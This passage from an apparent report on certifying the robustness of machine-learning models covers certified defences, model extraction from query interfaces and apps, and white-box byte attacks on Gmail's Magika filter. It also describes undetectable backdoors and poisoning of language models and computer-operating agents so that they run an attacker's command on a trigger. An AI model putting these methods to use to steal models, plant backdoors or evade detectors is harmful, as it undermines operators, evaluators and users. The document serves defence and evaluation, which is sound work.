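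On CIFAR-10, with noise of 0.5, the median change was 0.83 with the new attack and 0.92 with PGD, and the new attack took about a quarter of the time. On ImageNet, the median was 1.14 with the new attack and 2.05 with PGD, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of pictures and PGD on 82%. Each median covers only the pictures on which that attack succeeded, so the ImageNet comparison may overstate the new attack's advantage.

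The attack did not break any proof, since every change it found was longer than the radius. Cullen and colleagues nevertheless advise operators to keep the radii and vote shares confidential, because anyone who knows the vote share and the noise level can calculate the radius. Confidentiality is sensible for the web service but does little against an attacker who has the weights and can run the vote privately. A security certificate can avoid most of the problem by stating the share of test pictures with a proof, but not each picture's radius.

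### How much anyone can prove today

Proved accuracy is still well below the accuracy models achieve in attack tests. On CIFAR-10, Brau and colleagues give the best attack-tested accuracy as 74%. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues proved an accuracy of 32% against attackers who can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, the limit on RobustBench's main list. The proved figure is old and comes from a different model, so the true robust accuracy of either model need not lie between the two figures. Brau and colleagues also note that a model can be robust without anyone being able to prove it.

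*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives more recent figures for ImageNet. Its method uses the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. Dividing the score by this constant gives a proved distance, as in the earlier proof for the three-feature sign classifier. Hu and colleagues build a large network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, so the constant is at most 1. A single pass through the network gives both the label and the proof.

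The table shows Zargarbashi and colleagues' results for changes of length up to 0.14, enough to shift a single colour value by 36 levels. The comparison is only approximate because the models differ.

| Method | Passes through the model per picture | Guarantee | Accuracy with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 1 | For each picture | 41% |
| Randomised smoothing | 2,000 | For each picture, with a small chance of sampling error | 56% |
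| ProxC | 51 | On average over many pictures | 49% |

Smoothing gives the highest accuracy here but takes 2,000 passes. Its accuracy falls to 48% for changes of length 0.5 and 41% for changes of length 0.75. An important limitation of such certificates is that they mostly cover changes too small for a person to notice, while many real attackers do not need to hide their changes.

ProxC, which Zargarbashi and colleagues introduced in November 2026, needs less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. They first run the full smoothing proof on a few hundred sample pictures and note which ones it fails to certify. They then choose a confidence threshold that the model rarely exceeds on noisy copies of those uncertified pictures. In use, the product chooses a label by a vote among 50 noisy copies of the input picture, and approves the label if the model's confidence on one further noisy copy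 is above the threshold.

The guarantee limits how often the product approves a label that an attacker has changed, for example to 5% of all pictures. Zargarbashi and colleagues must therefore set a stricter limit on the sample pictures. With noise of 0.5 and changes of length 0.14, the formula for the vote share lowers the limit from 5% to about 2.7%, so that an attacker's change can raise the rate to 5% at most. For changes of length 0.5, the limit on the samples drops to about 0.4%, which helps explain why ProxC's accuracy falls to 28%.

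The product can also use ProxC as a first check and run the full proof only when ProxC does not approve the label. This takes an average of 829 passes per picture instead of 2,000.

The 5% limit holds for the worst permitted change to each picture, but only on average over pictures. The rate can be higher for a particular kind of sign, which an attacker could choose. The guarantee also assumes that the original pictures resemble the samples. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method for tasks where some error is tolerable, such as audits of large collections or monitoring. It would be poor evidence for a Common Criteria evaluation, because one successful attack can be enough to fail a product.

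### Proofs as evidence for a certificate

Aviation shows why certifiers might want mathematical evidence about a model. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain that under aircraft software standards, developers are expected to trace each line of code to a requirement. Nobody can do this for the weights of a trained model. Formal methods, which use mathematics to establish what a system can and cannot do, can provide some of the missing evidence by proving properties such as robustness. Vidot and colleagues consider robustness only part of showing that a model performs its intended function safely.

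The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The user has to state which property to prove and the range of inputs over which it should hold, much as a security target would have to define the perturbation set. Interval bounds fit this approach well, but a smoothing result holds only with a stated probability, so a certification body would have to decide whether to accept smoothing as well.

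In a Common Criteria evaluation, a proof would let the laboratory dismiss every attack within the perturbation set on the pictures the proof covers, without estimating the attacker's time, skill or knowledge. This would hold even if the weights leaked. But the laboratory would still have to score attacks outside the set, and the easiest of those could decide the result. If a passer-by can easily fool the camera with stickers, the product fails every level, whatever the supplier has proved about small pixel changes.

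## When outsiders copy or obtain the model

A robustness proof still holds if the weights leak, but a black-box test result may no longer apply. Once an outsider has the sign classifier's weights, or a good enough copy of the model, the black-box figure of 78% no longer applies to the attackers the product faces, even though the product is unchanged.

### Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, an attacker sends inputs to a model and uses the answers to build a copy. Copying the three-feature sign classifier took four queries. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) that researchers copied a credit-risk model on the BigML platform in 2016 with 1,150 queries in 10 minutes. They point out that extraction breaks no traditional access rule, because any customer could send the same queries. An operator who watches only for break-ins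 may never learn that a copy exists.

Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into the headers of emails, where researchers could collect them. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could train a copy of the model on these scores and use it to write malicious emails that the filter would rate favourably. The weakness affected versions up to 8 September 2019.

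Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a CVSS severity of 3.7 out of 10 (low) under version 3 and 4.3 (medium) under version 2 in *CVE-2019-20634* (2020). The security company Intruder breaks down the version 3 score on its own page about the weakness, also titled *CVE-2019-20634*. The attack works over a network and needs no privileges, but its complexity is high. It causes a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. The score therefore covers information leaked about the model but not the malicious emails that the copy helps to deliver. A buyer would learn little from the "low" rating about how well the filter resists an attacker who has practised on a copy.

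Large language models are much harder to copy. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of several OpenAI models through the public interface. The last layer of such a model turns a short list of internal numbers into a score for every word in a large vocabulary. Suppose the list has only two numbers and the vocabulary has four words. Two queries return the scores (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 3). A third returns (2, 1, 5, 5), which is twice the first answer plus the second. If every further answer is a mixture of the first two, the attacker knows that the list has two numbers. The attacker can also work out the layer's weights from the same answers, up to an unknown mixing of those two numbers.

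OpenAI's interface showed scores for only the five most likely words, but customers could raise the score of any word. The researchers worked through the whole vocabulary by raising the scores of four words at a time and comparing them with a fixed fifth word. For OpenAI's small "ada" model, recovering the final layer took fewer than 20 million queries and cost $4. For one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they spent $200 to recover only the length of the list of numbers that feeds into that layer, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000.

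OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than the last layer, and no immediate practical use for that layer. Eight months later, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) still described the known attacks on large language models as stealing isolated components, such as this layer or a hidden prompt. An attacker with one layer still has far less access than a white-box attacker.

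### Published weights and surrogate models

Google published Magika, a model that identifies file types, and also used it in Gmail to send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that the published weights were the same as those in Gmail, so anyone could mount a white-box attack on the production model.

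The researchers changed only bytes that do not affect how a file works, such as those in comments. Changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases across seven common file types. With Google's permission, they then sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, and it arrived. Besides fooling the model, they had to pick a PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed and remove its file extension.

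An obvious remedy is to retrain the model and keep the new weights private, but an attacker can train a surrogate on similar data and use it to prepare files. With one surrogate and 10 changed bytes, the attack succeeded 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the real weights. Searching for changes that fooled several surrogates at once raised the success rate close to that of a direct attack.

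Google's engineers could also change which parts of a file the model reads. This made a single surrogate much less useful, but attackers who trained up to 4,096 surrogates with different settings got above 90% again. This requires similar data and computing power, but hardly any access to the product.

### Reading the model out of an app or a device

When a model runs on a customer's phone, the attacker may be able to copy the file. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Chinese and US app stores. Of the apps that ran models on the phone, 41% did not protect them at all. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), the same research found that models could still be extracted from 66% of the apps with some protection. Together, these figures mean that an attacker could extract a model from about 80% of the apps that ran models on the phone.

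*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps, and a tool, DeMistify, that automatically extracted and reused the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 top apps. Compiling a model into program code is also weak protection, because another tool converted such code back into a usable model with 99% accuracy for 18 common designs.

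Apple's own models are also exposed. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files, mostly from system software that Apple distributes publicly, and found unencrypted weights in 368 of them. An attacker doesn't need an iPhone to obtain those files.

In an earlier Apple case, which became public in 2021, the company had proposed using a model called NeuralHash to check photographs on users' devices against known images of child sexual abuse. NeuralHash turns each picture into a 96-bit code and is meant to give similar pictures similar codes. AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* reported that a Reddit user had found a version of NeuralHash in software already on people's phones and rebuilt it as a working program. By 18 August, somebody had produced two different pictures with the same code, according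 to Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021).

Apple replied that the extracted version was out of date and that the company would not use it. The Educated Guesswork blog post *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argued that the discovery was unsurprising and changed little. Apple later withdrew the proposal after strong criticism over privacy and security.

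Secrecy might not have protected NeuralHash for long anyway. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found different faces with the same code after computing about 65,000 codes, when in theory this should take about 280 trillion. They needed only the ability to run NeuralHash, not knowledge of its design. They write that it is still on all Apple devices, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed.

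If a device hides the file properly, the attacker can try to infer the weights from its power consumption. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated this attack and found it much harder than recovering an encryption key. Without measurement noise, recovering a key takes fewer than ten recordings, but copying a small eight-layer image model takes 5,000. For a common 21-layer model, even 200,000 recordings were not enough. With realistic noise, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million. A carmaker that closes the test port and encrypts the weights could therefore make extraction very difficult, at least by this method.

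### Theft, and why a replacement may not help

An attacker can also break into the server that holds the model. In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) studied what the owner can do afterwards. They prepared adversarial images on a leaked model, using three kinds of attack on four image tasks. The images fooled the leaked model 97.2% of the time and a newly trained replacement 86.6% of the time, even though the researchers had trained the replacement to be somewhat different.

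They therefore added a filter that runs each incoming picture through both models. An attacker's picture is tuned to the leaked model, so it usually fits that model suspiciously better than the new one. After a single leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of the attacks. When attackers combined several leaked versions, the system kept their success rate at or below 20% for up to about seven to ten leaks.

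This meant wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary pictures, which could be acceptable for a photo service but not for a car that has to read every sign. If no false alarms were allowed, the system could recover from only about four leaks. Recovery also depends on the owner noticing each leak and storing the training data somewhere safer than the model.

The routes compare as follows. The years are those of the studies, except for the credit model, which researchers copied in 2016.

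| Route | Example | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Credit-risk model, 2016 | 1,150 queries and 10 minutes | A working copy |
| Queries | OpenAI's ada, 2024 | Under 20 million queries, costing $4 | One layer |
| Surrogate | Retrained Magika, 2025 | Similar data and one trained model | 35% success with 10 bytes changed |
| Phone app | Android apps, 2020 | Fairly simple analysis | Models from about 80% of apps |
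| Power measurements | Simulated devices, 2026 | Over ten million recordings for the first layer | No full copy under realistic noise |
| Theft | Image classifiers, 2022 | A server break-in | 97% success on the leaked model, 87% on its replacement |
| Publication | Magika, 2025 | A free download | 90% success with 13 bytes changed |

### Are weights a key or a design?

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A design is hard to keep secret and hard to replace, whereas a key is small and can be changed by its owner. On this view, a product's robustness should not depend on hiding the model's architecture or its defences.

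The principle does not settle whether a test should assume that the attacker has the weights. A supplier could argue that the weights are the key, and that a white-box test is as unfair as giving a burglar the key before testing the lock. This argument has some merit, since the weights are numbers that the supplier can keep secret and replace by retraining.

But a model's weights are closer to a design than to a key in three respects. Replacing a stolen key makes it useless, while a stolen model often remains useful to an attacker after the original is retrained. Most of the attacks that Shan and colleagues prepared on a leaked model also worked on its replacement. A thief also needs the exact key, whereas an approximate copy of a model is often good enough for preparing adversarial inputs, as Qaiss and colleagues point out. Finally, suppliers may leave the same weights in use for years.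 Of the six text-message filter files that Agyemang and colleagues found on an iPhone X running iOS 16.7, four were identical to files in iOS 26.1.

A supplier can add a real secret key. Nasr and colleagues trained a model on files scrambled with one round of AES, a standard cipher, and scrambled each new file the same way before the model read it. An attacker who trained 512 surrogates with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed even 20% of the time. Google now uses this defence in Gmail. It roughly follows Kerckhoffs's principle, because the method is public and only the key and the production weights are secret.

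This defence would be harder to use in the camera unit. Every car would contain both the key and the weights, and an attacker who extracted both would have white-box access again. Changing the key also means retraining the model. Nasr and colleagues suspect that scrambling works well for identifying file types because the types differ so clearly from each other. They don't know whether it would suit harder tasks, which might include recognising road signs in poor light.

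### Do real attackers need the model?

The main objection to white-box testing is that real attackers have easier options. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by university and industry researchers, argues that attackers mostly use simple tactics and that security teams therefore give adversarial inputs a low priority.

One case that Apruzzese and colleagues discuss is Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers of defence. Most attacks fail in the early layers, which do not necessarily use machine learning. Another case is the phishing-page detector mentioned earlier, which was fooled by tricks that had been around for decades. They found no evidence that anybody had used gradients to attack it, but they admit that such evidence would be very hard to get. They also want threat models to include the attacker's working time,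 because an attack that needs few queries may take a person many hours to prepare.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to systems that detect intruders in computer networks. An outsider normally has neither the model nor any way to query it, so resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, add that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system.

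The critics are right that a laboratory should start with simple attacks. Since the easiest successful attack decides a Common Criteria evaluation, a laboratory that computes gradients for weeks without trying simple tricks is wasting its effort. Agyemang and colleagues, for example, got Apple's filter for Indian English to change its label for 13 of 20 text messages by inserting invisible characters, which requires no gradients.

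Having the model helps even an attacker who uses only simple tricks, because they can try thousands on a private copy without anyone noticing. In Gmail's case, the white-box attack may have been the easy option. Nasr and colleagues argue that changing a few bytes to misroute a file is easier than writing malware that gets past the specialised scanner. They are researchers, not criminals, so their attack doesn't refute the claim about what attackers usually do, but it shows that the claim depends on the product. The claim is much more convincing for a detector inside a company's network than for a model in a phone or a car.

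Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since these attackers are more common. That seems right, and a certificate could reasonably include such a result if the certifier states what knowledge the attacker lacks.

### What a certification scheme could do

The simplest measure is an expiry date, which limits how long buyers rely on an old test. This helps against attacks that improve gradually, but a leak can happen at any time. If the weights leak two months into a three-year certificate, buyers could go on assuming that attackers don't have them for another 34 months.

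A scheme could also require re-evaluation when the assumed access changes. The certificate would list the events that trigger it, for example:

- a break-in at a server that holds the weights
- publication of the model, or of another model with nearly the same weights
- a successful extraction from any one unit
- an interface change that shows customers more of the model's scores

The laboratory would then rescore the known attacks. In the earlier scoring example, the web service would fail every level after a leak, so it would need a new model or a new defence.

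If the supplier replaces the model, the laboratory should first test the replacement on the altered pictures that fooled the old one. The white-box attack on the sign classifier worked on 380 photographs. If altered signs fooled the replacement at the transfer rate Shan and colleagues measured, about 340 of those pictures would still work. Assuming the replacement classifies the same 900 photographs correctly without an attack, its robust accuracy could then be at most 56%, even against an attacker who has never seen the new weights. A promise of at least 60% robust accuracy against black-box attackers would therefore be false from the first day.

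Re-evaluation only works if someone notices the leak and reports it. A customer who copies the model through ordinary queries leaves no obvious trace, and neither does a car owner who reads out the weights from their own car. The supplier also has a commercial reason not to look hard for leaks.

White-box testing before certification is the better default for anything shipped to customers. It will sometimes fail a product that nobody would have attacked this way, and it takes laboratory time that the critics would spend elsewhere. A supplier who objects could be allowed to show that the weights are hard to extract, provided the laboratory tests that protection too. Power measurements suggest that some devices could pass such a test, while the app studies suggest that most phone apps would not.

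The web service is harder to judge because its weights stay on the operator's servers. A certification scheme could accept a black-box result for it if the laboratory had also attacked the service using surrogate models trained on similar data, and if a leak of the weights triggered re-evaluation. The certificate should still give the white-box result next to the black-box one, so that buyers know in advance how much protection they would lose in a leak.

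## Insiders and suppliers who can alter the model

An outsider has to search for inputs on which the finished sign classifier fails. An engineer at the supplier can cause such failures by changing the training data or the weights before the product ships. Insiders may also be able to interfere with the evaluation or change the threshold, the score above which the model reports a stop sign. The effect on a robustness figure depends on what they change and when.

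| What the insider changes | Figure measured before the change | Figure measured after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Lapses once the supplier retrains the model | True for the inputs tested, but can miss hidden failures |
| Weights | Lapses at once | True for the inputs tested, but can miss hidden failures |
| Threshold | Lapses, although the weights are the same | Valid for the new threshold only |
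| Test pictures or records | Still valid if the laboratory kept its own copy | Unreliable, and probably too high |

The threshold is easy to overlook as something an insider could alter. In the three-feature example, the photograph scored 0.10 against a threshold of zero, and no shift below about 0.083 could hide the stop sign. If an insider raises the threshold to 0.05, the model still recognises the photograph, but a shift of about 0.042 can now hide the sign. An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the change.

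### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger known to the attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly alter any application, for example by changing the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants without the bank noticing.

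If a bank can only query a model, the company supplying it can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The supplier adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature and changes the classifier's answer when it finds one. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature.

In the sign classifier, the signature could be stored in the lowest bit of some of the picture's colour values. Setting these bits changes each value by at most one brightness level out of 255. If only one 128-bit code is valid for each picture, an unsigned picture passes the check by chance about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries.

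Like much of cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they do, no efficient tester without the key can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. A bank with the weights might still notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it.

Their other result covers the case where the bank has the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain networks with one hidden layer. One such network multiplies the input by many random sets of numbers, takes the cosine of each result and learns only how to weight the cosines. The company tampers with the random numbers so that adding the secret key to any input shifts each cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign. If the weighted cosines are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2, adding the key changes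 their sum from 0.3 to −0.3, which changes the model's answer.

| | The bank can only query | The bank has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer |
| What the company adds | A signature check | Specially chosen random numbers |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems, or the planted clique problem, are hard |
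| Can others copy the trigger? | No, each input needs its own signature | Yes, after seeing one input before and after the change |

Lattice problems involve finding short distances in a regular, high-dimensional grid of points. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), by a group of cryptographers, reviews new results that include a quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but no better attack on unstructured ones. The backdoor proof uses arbitrary lattices, so it appears unaffected.

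The planted clique problem is to find a group of points, all connected to one another, hidden in a random network. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for its hard cases, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026).

### What a laboratory can conclude from queries

A laboratory that can only query a supplier's model cannot rule out a backdoor, however many queries it makes. Suppose the sign classifier contains the signature check. The laboratory's attacks would still give upper bounds of 78% and 52% on robust accuracy, and both would be formally correct. But robust accuracy against anyone with the key would be zero, because every photograph can be misclassified after a change well within the permitted 8 brightness levels.

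Interval bounds would reveal the problem, because a correct calculation on the complete delivered model could not prove 410 photographs robust if each had a failure nearby. The laboratory would also have to account for rounding errors, since Murray found many more false proofs when an adversary chose the weights.

For the networks in the white-box result, however, no efficient method can prove even the honestly trained versions robust against changes as large as the backdoor needs. Such a method would have to fail on the backdoored versions, and this difference would reveal the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call undetectable backdoors a roadblock to certifying robustness.

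If the laboratory had only query access, the certificate should state that it assumes an honest supplier. This assumption matters most for the web service, where customers upload exact pixel values. A camera lens would probably destroy a signature in the lowest bits of those values, although error-correcting codes can make such triggers less fragile.

### Newer backdoors in larger models

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that in the lattice-based version of the 2022 white-box result, an attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. A laboratory might therefore fail such a network in an ordinary white-box test, whether or not it contains the backdoor.

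Their own construction works for deep networks with a fixed random first layer and certain limits on the other layers. Models with and without the backdoor are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help tell them apart. Here the key instead lets the supplier find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which could cause false matches in a system that compares images.

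In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in ordinary image classifiers, including some for traffic signs. Their largest traffic-sign model classified 97.6% of normal pictures correctly, down from 98.0% before the change. With the trigger, it gave the attacker's chosen label for 71% of pictures on average, although the rate varied widely between runs. Across all the models, three detection tools did little better than guessing.

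The proof that nobody can detect these backdoors compares each backdoored model with a clean model whose weights have had random noise added. A laboratory that had a digital fingerprint of the honestly trained weights would still know that the weights had changed, but not whether the change was harmless.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Washing hands removes germs that nobody can see, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, apply the same idea to backdoors. They start from an older technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and somebody has made it give a wrong answer for 37 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 81, and proceeds as follows:

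1. Ask for 37 + 81, which gives 18.
2. Ask for 25 − 81, which gives 44.
3. Ask for 18 + 44, which gives 62, the correct answer to 37 + 25.

The program never receives 37 and 25 together, so the backdoor has no effect. Repeating the process with other random numbers and taking the most common answer corrects occasional errors.

The defender can query the model on two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one, then calculate the answer for the suspicious input from those two results. This works if the correct answers nearly follow a linear rule. The paper has other methods for polynomials and for some simple yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the correct labels for road signs follow any such rule, so a laboratory cannot yet rely on this defence for the sign classifier.

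Randomised smoothing is available today, and its noise would destroy a signature in the lowest bits. But a supplier who knows the noise level can design a trigger that changes the input by more than the proved radius. The supplier can also make the model misclassify almost every input close to one chosen picture, so that the majority vote over noisy copies of that picture is stable but wrong.

### How little poisoned data is enough

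Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to a model's training data. It can give outsiders some of an insider's influence, because developers of language models collect much of their data from the public web.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

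The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. They tested only simple behaviours, and further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors. They did not test whether backdoors from the initial training survive the later stages that turn a model into a product.

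In a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters to operate a computer, poisoning 0.1% of the initial training text and using only clean data afterwards. When the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's request, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of requests. It performed about as well as a clean model on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

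This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the training data contained about 500,000 of them. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rarer trigger, the backdoor worked for only 1.4% of requests. The figure of 250 documents is therefore not a general threshold. Neither study tested image classifiers.

An attacker who can only poison data is also weaker in one respect than one who can write the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that a model learns only from the labels of poisoned examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can learn to recognise it by repeating the training. This could help after an incident, but a laboratory testing a new product usually has no such examples.

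### How much access should evaluators have?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that evaluators need the weights even if customers will only query the system. Queries cover a tiny share of the possible inputs and can easily miss rare failures, including backdoors. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

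With the weights, evaluators can run gradient attacks, study the model's internal workings and retrain it briefly to see whether suppressed abilities return. Casper and colleagues also want evaluators to see the code, the training data and the developer's own test results.

One objection to giving evaluators this access is that it could expose trade secrets or cause the weights to leak. Casper and colleagues propose letting evaluators run their own programs on the model without copying it, or work in secure rooms at the developer's site. Confidentiality agreements could add legal protection, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues also point out that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

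Under these safeguards, the evaluation runs on the developer's servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) objects that this puts the evaluation's integrity at risk. A dishonest insider could copy the tests or run them on a different model than the one in the product. The laboratory should at least check the fingerprint of the weights and keep some tests secret until the last moment.

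*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, arguing that query results show how a system behaves in practice and that black-box access avoids some of the risks of deeper access. That is a good reason to include black-box tests, but they cannot show that a supplier is honest.

Developers of the most advanced AI systems still decide how much evaluators see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals and training data as highly limited. Common Criteria laboratories are better placed because they already handle confidential designs and, at higher assurance levels, source code.

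Casper and colleagues make a strong case that evaluators who have the model's weights find more ordinary faults. But the white-box backdoors show that even full access to a finished model may not reveal deliberate tampering, so the laboratory also needs evidence about how the supplier made the model.

### Checking how the supplier made the model

In the Common Criteria, the requirements that guard against tampering by insiders and suppliers are called "life-cycle support". In a site visit, evaluators check whether the developer follows its rules on who can enter the building, log in to the development systems and change the product. Configuration control gives every version of every part an identifier and records changes. At the strictest level, the person who accepts a part into the system cannot be the one who developed it. Delivery procedures help the customer confirm that the product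 is the one the laboratory evaluated.

These controls work well for weights and thresholds. The laboratory can record a fingerprint of each, and the carmaker can check the files in each camera unit against them. If an engineer changes either after the evaluation, the fingerprints no longer match. The controls are less effective against changes made before the evaluation, because the laboratory would then fingerprint a model that already contains the backdoor.

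Training data is harder to cover. A fingerprint can show that nobody has changed the data since a certain date, and provenance records can show where each picture came from and who labelled it, but neither shows that the labels were right or that the original source was trustworthy.

Spot checks help only if the poisoned share is fairly large. Suppose 100 of the sign classifier's 100,000 training pictures are poisoned. If the laboratory inspects 1,000 at random, it has about a 37% chance of missing all the poisoned ones. Inspecting 3,000 reduces that chance to about 5%.

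For the 13-billion-parameter language model, the laboratory would have to read almost two million documents to have the same 95% chance of seeing one of the 250 harmful ones, assuming documents of similar length. It would also have to recognise that document as harmful. Hu and colleagues expect filtering to be difficult for similar reasons, and think it is more practical to check the model's actions before they are carried out.

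A supplier of a small model could let the laboratory retrain it from the recorded data and code. The laboratory should choose the random numbers itself, because the white-box backdoor from 2022 would survive a check that covered only the data and the training program. If the supplier then ships the retrained model, nobody at the supplier can have tampered with its weights or random numbers. Poisoned pictures in the data would still affect the retrained model, so the supplier should also limit who can add data and have a second person check the labels.

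### Grading insiders

A security target could also state which insiders the supplier's controls are meant to stop. The research organisation RAND offers one possible scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defines five security levels, according to a summary of the same title from Irregular, a co-author's security company.

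*Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 as protection against criminal organisations and insiders, and level 5 as protection against a state that has made the company a priority target. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the approach to research methods and design knowledge, which employees can pass on in a short conversation.

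The scale is useful because it counts insiders as attackers, whereas many security targets assume that administrators are trustworthy. But it puts insiders at the same level as criminal gangs, although a labeller and the engineer who releases new versions have very different access. It also focuses on theft, while some attackers may want to manipulate the weights without stealing them, as SecurityWeek notes in its coverage of the report.

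A supplier could protect its weights well against copying and still let one engineer replace them unnoticed. A certificate that makes a robustness claim should state separately who can read the weights and who can change the data, weights or threshold without a second person's approval. If anyone can make such a change alone, the claim depends on that person's honesty, however well the model performed in laboratory tests.

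## What AI security standards require about attacker knowledge

A supplier can currently choose which attackers its robustness claim covers. Several newer laws and standards specific to AI security could narrow that choice. The EU's AI Act matters most because it is binding, but it contains very little about the attacker.

### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The protective measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must address poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model.

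The article does not specify what the attacker knows or how many queries the attacker can make, and it sets no minimum robust accuracy. It describes attackers only as "unauthorised third parties". A paying customer who uploads altered pictures would probably count, since permission to use a service is not permission to manipulate it. It is less clear whether an engineer at the supplier is a third party, so a company could argue that the article excludes its own staff, although the reference to poisoned data covers some of the harm they could do.

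The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 15 without changing its text. The article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a safety component of a product under EU product law. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

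Whether Article 15 applies to the sign classifier depends on its use. A web service that labels customers' photographs is probably not high-risk, but the classifier would be high-risk if a road authority used it as a safety component in managing traffic. The article does not directly apply to the car camera, because cars have their own approval rules. The EU plans to add corresponding requirements to those rules.

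### Who is responsible, the system's provider or the model's supplier?

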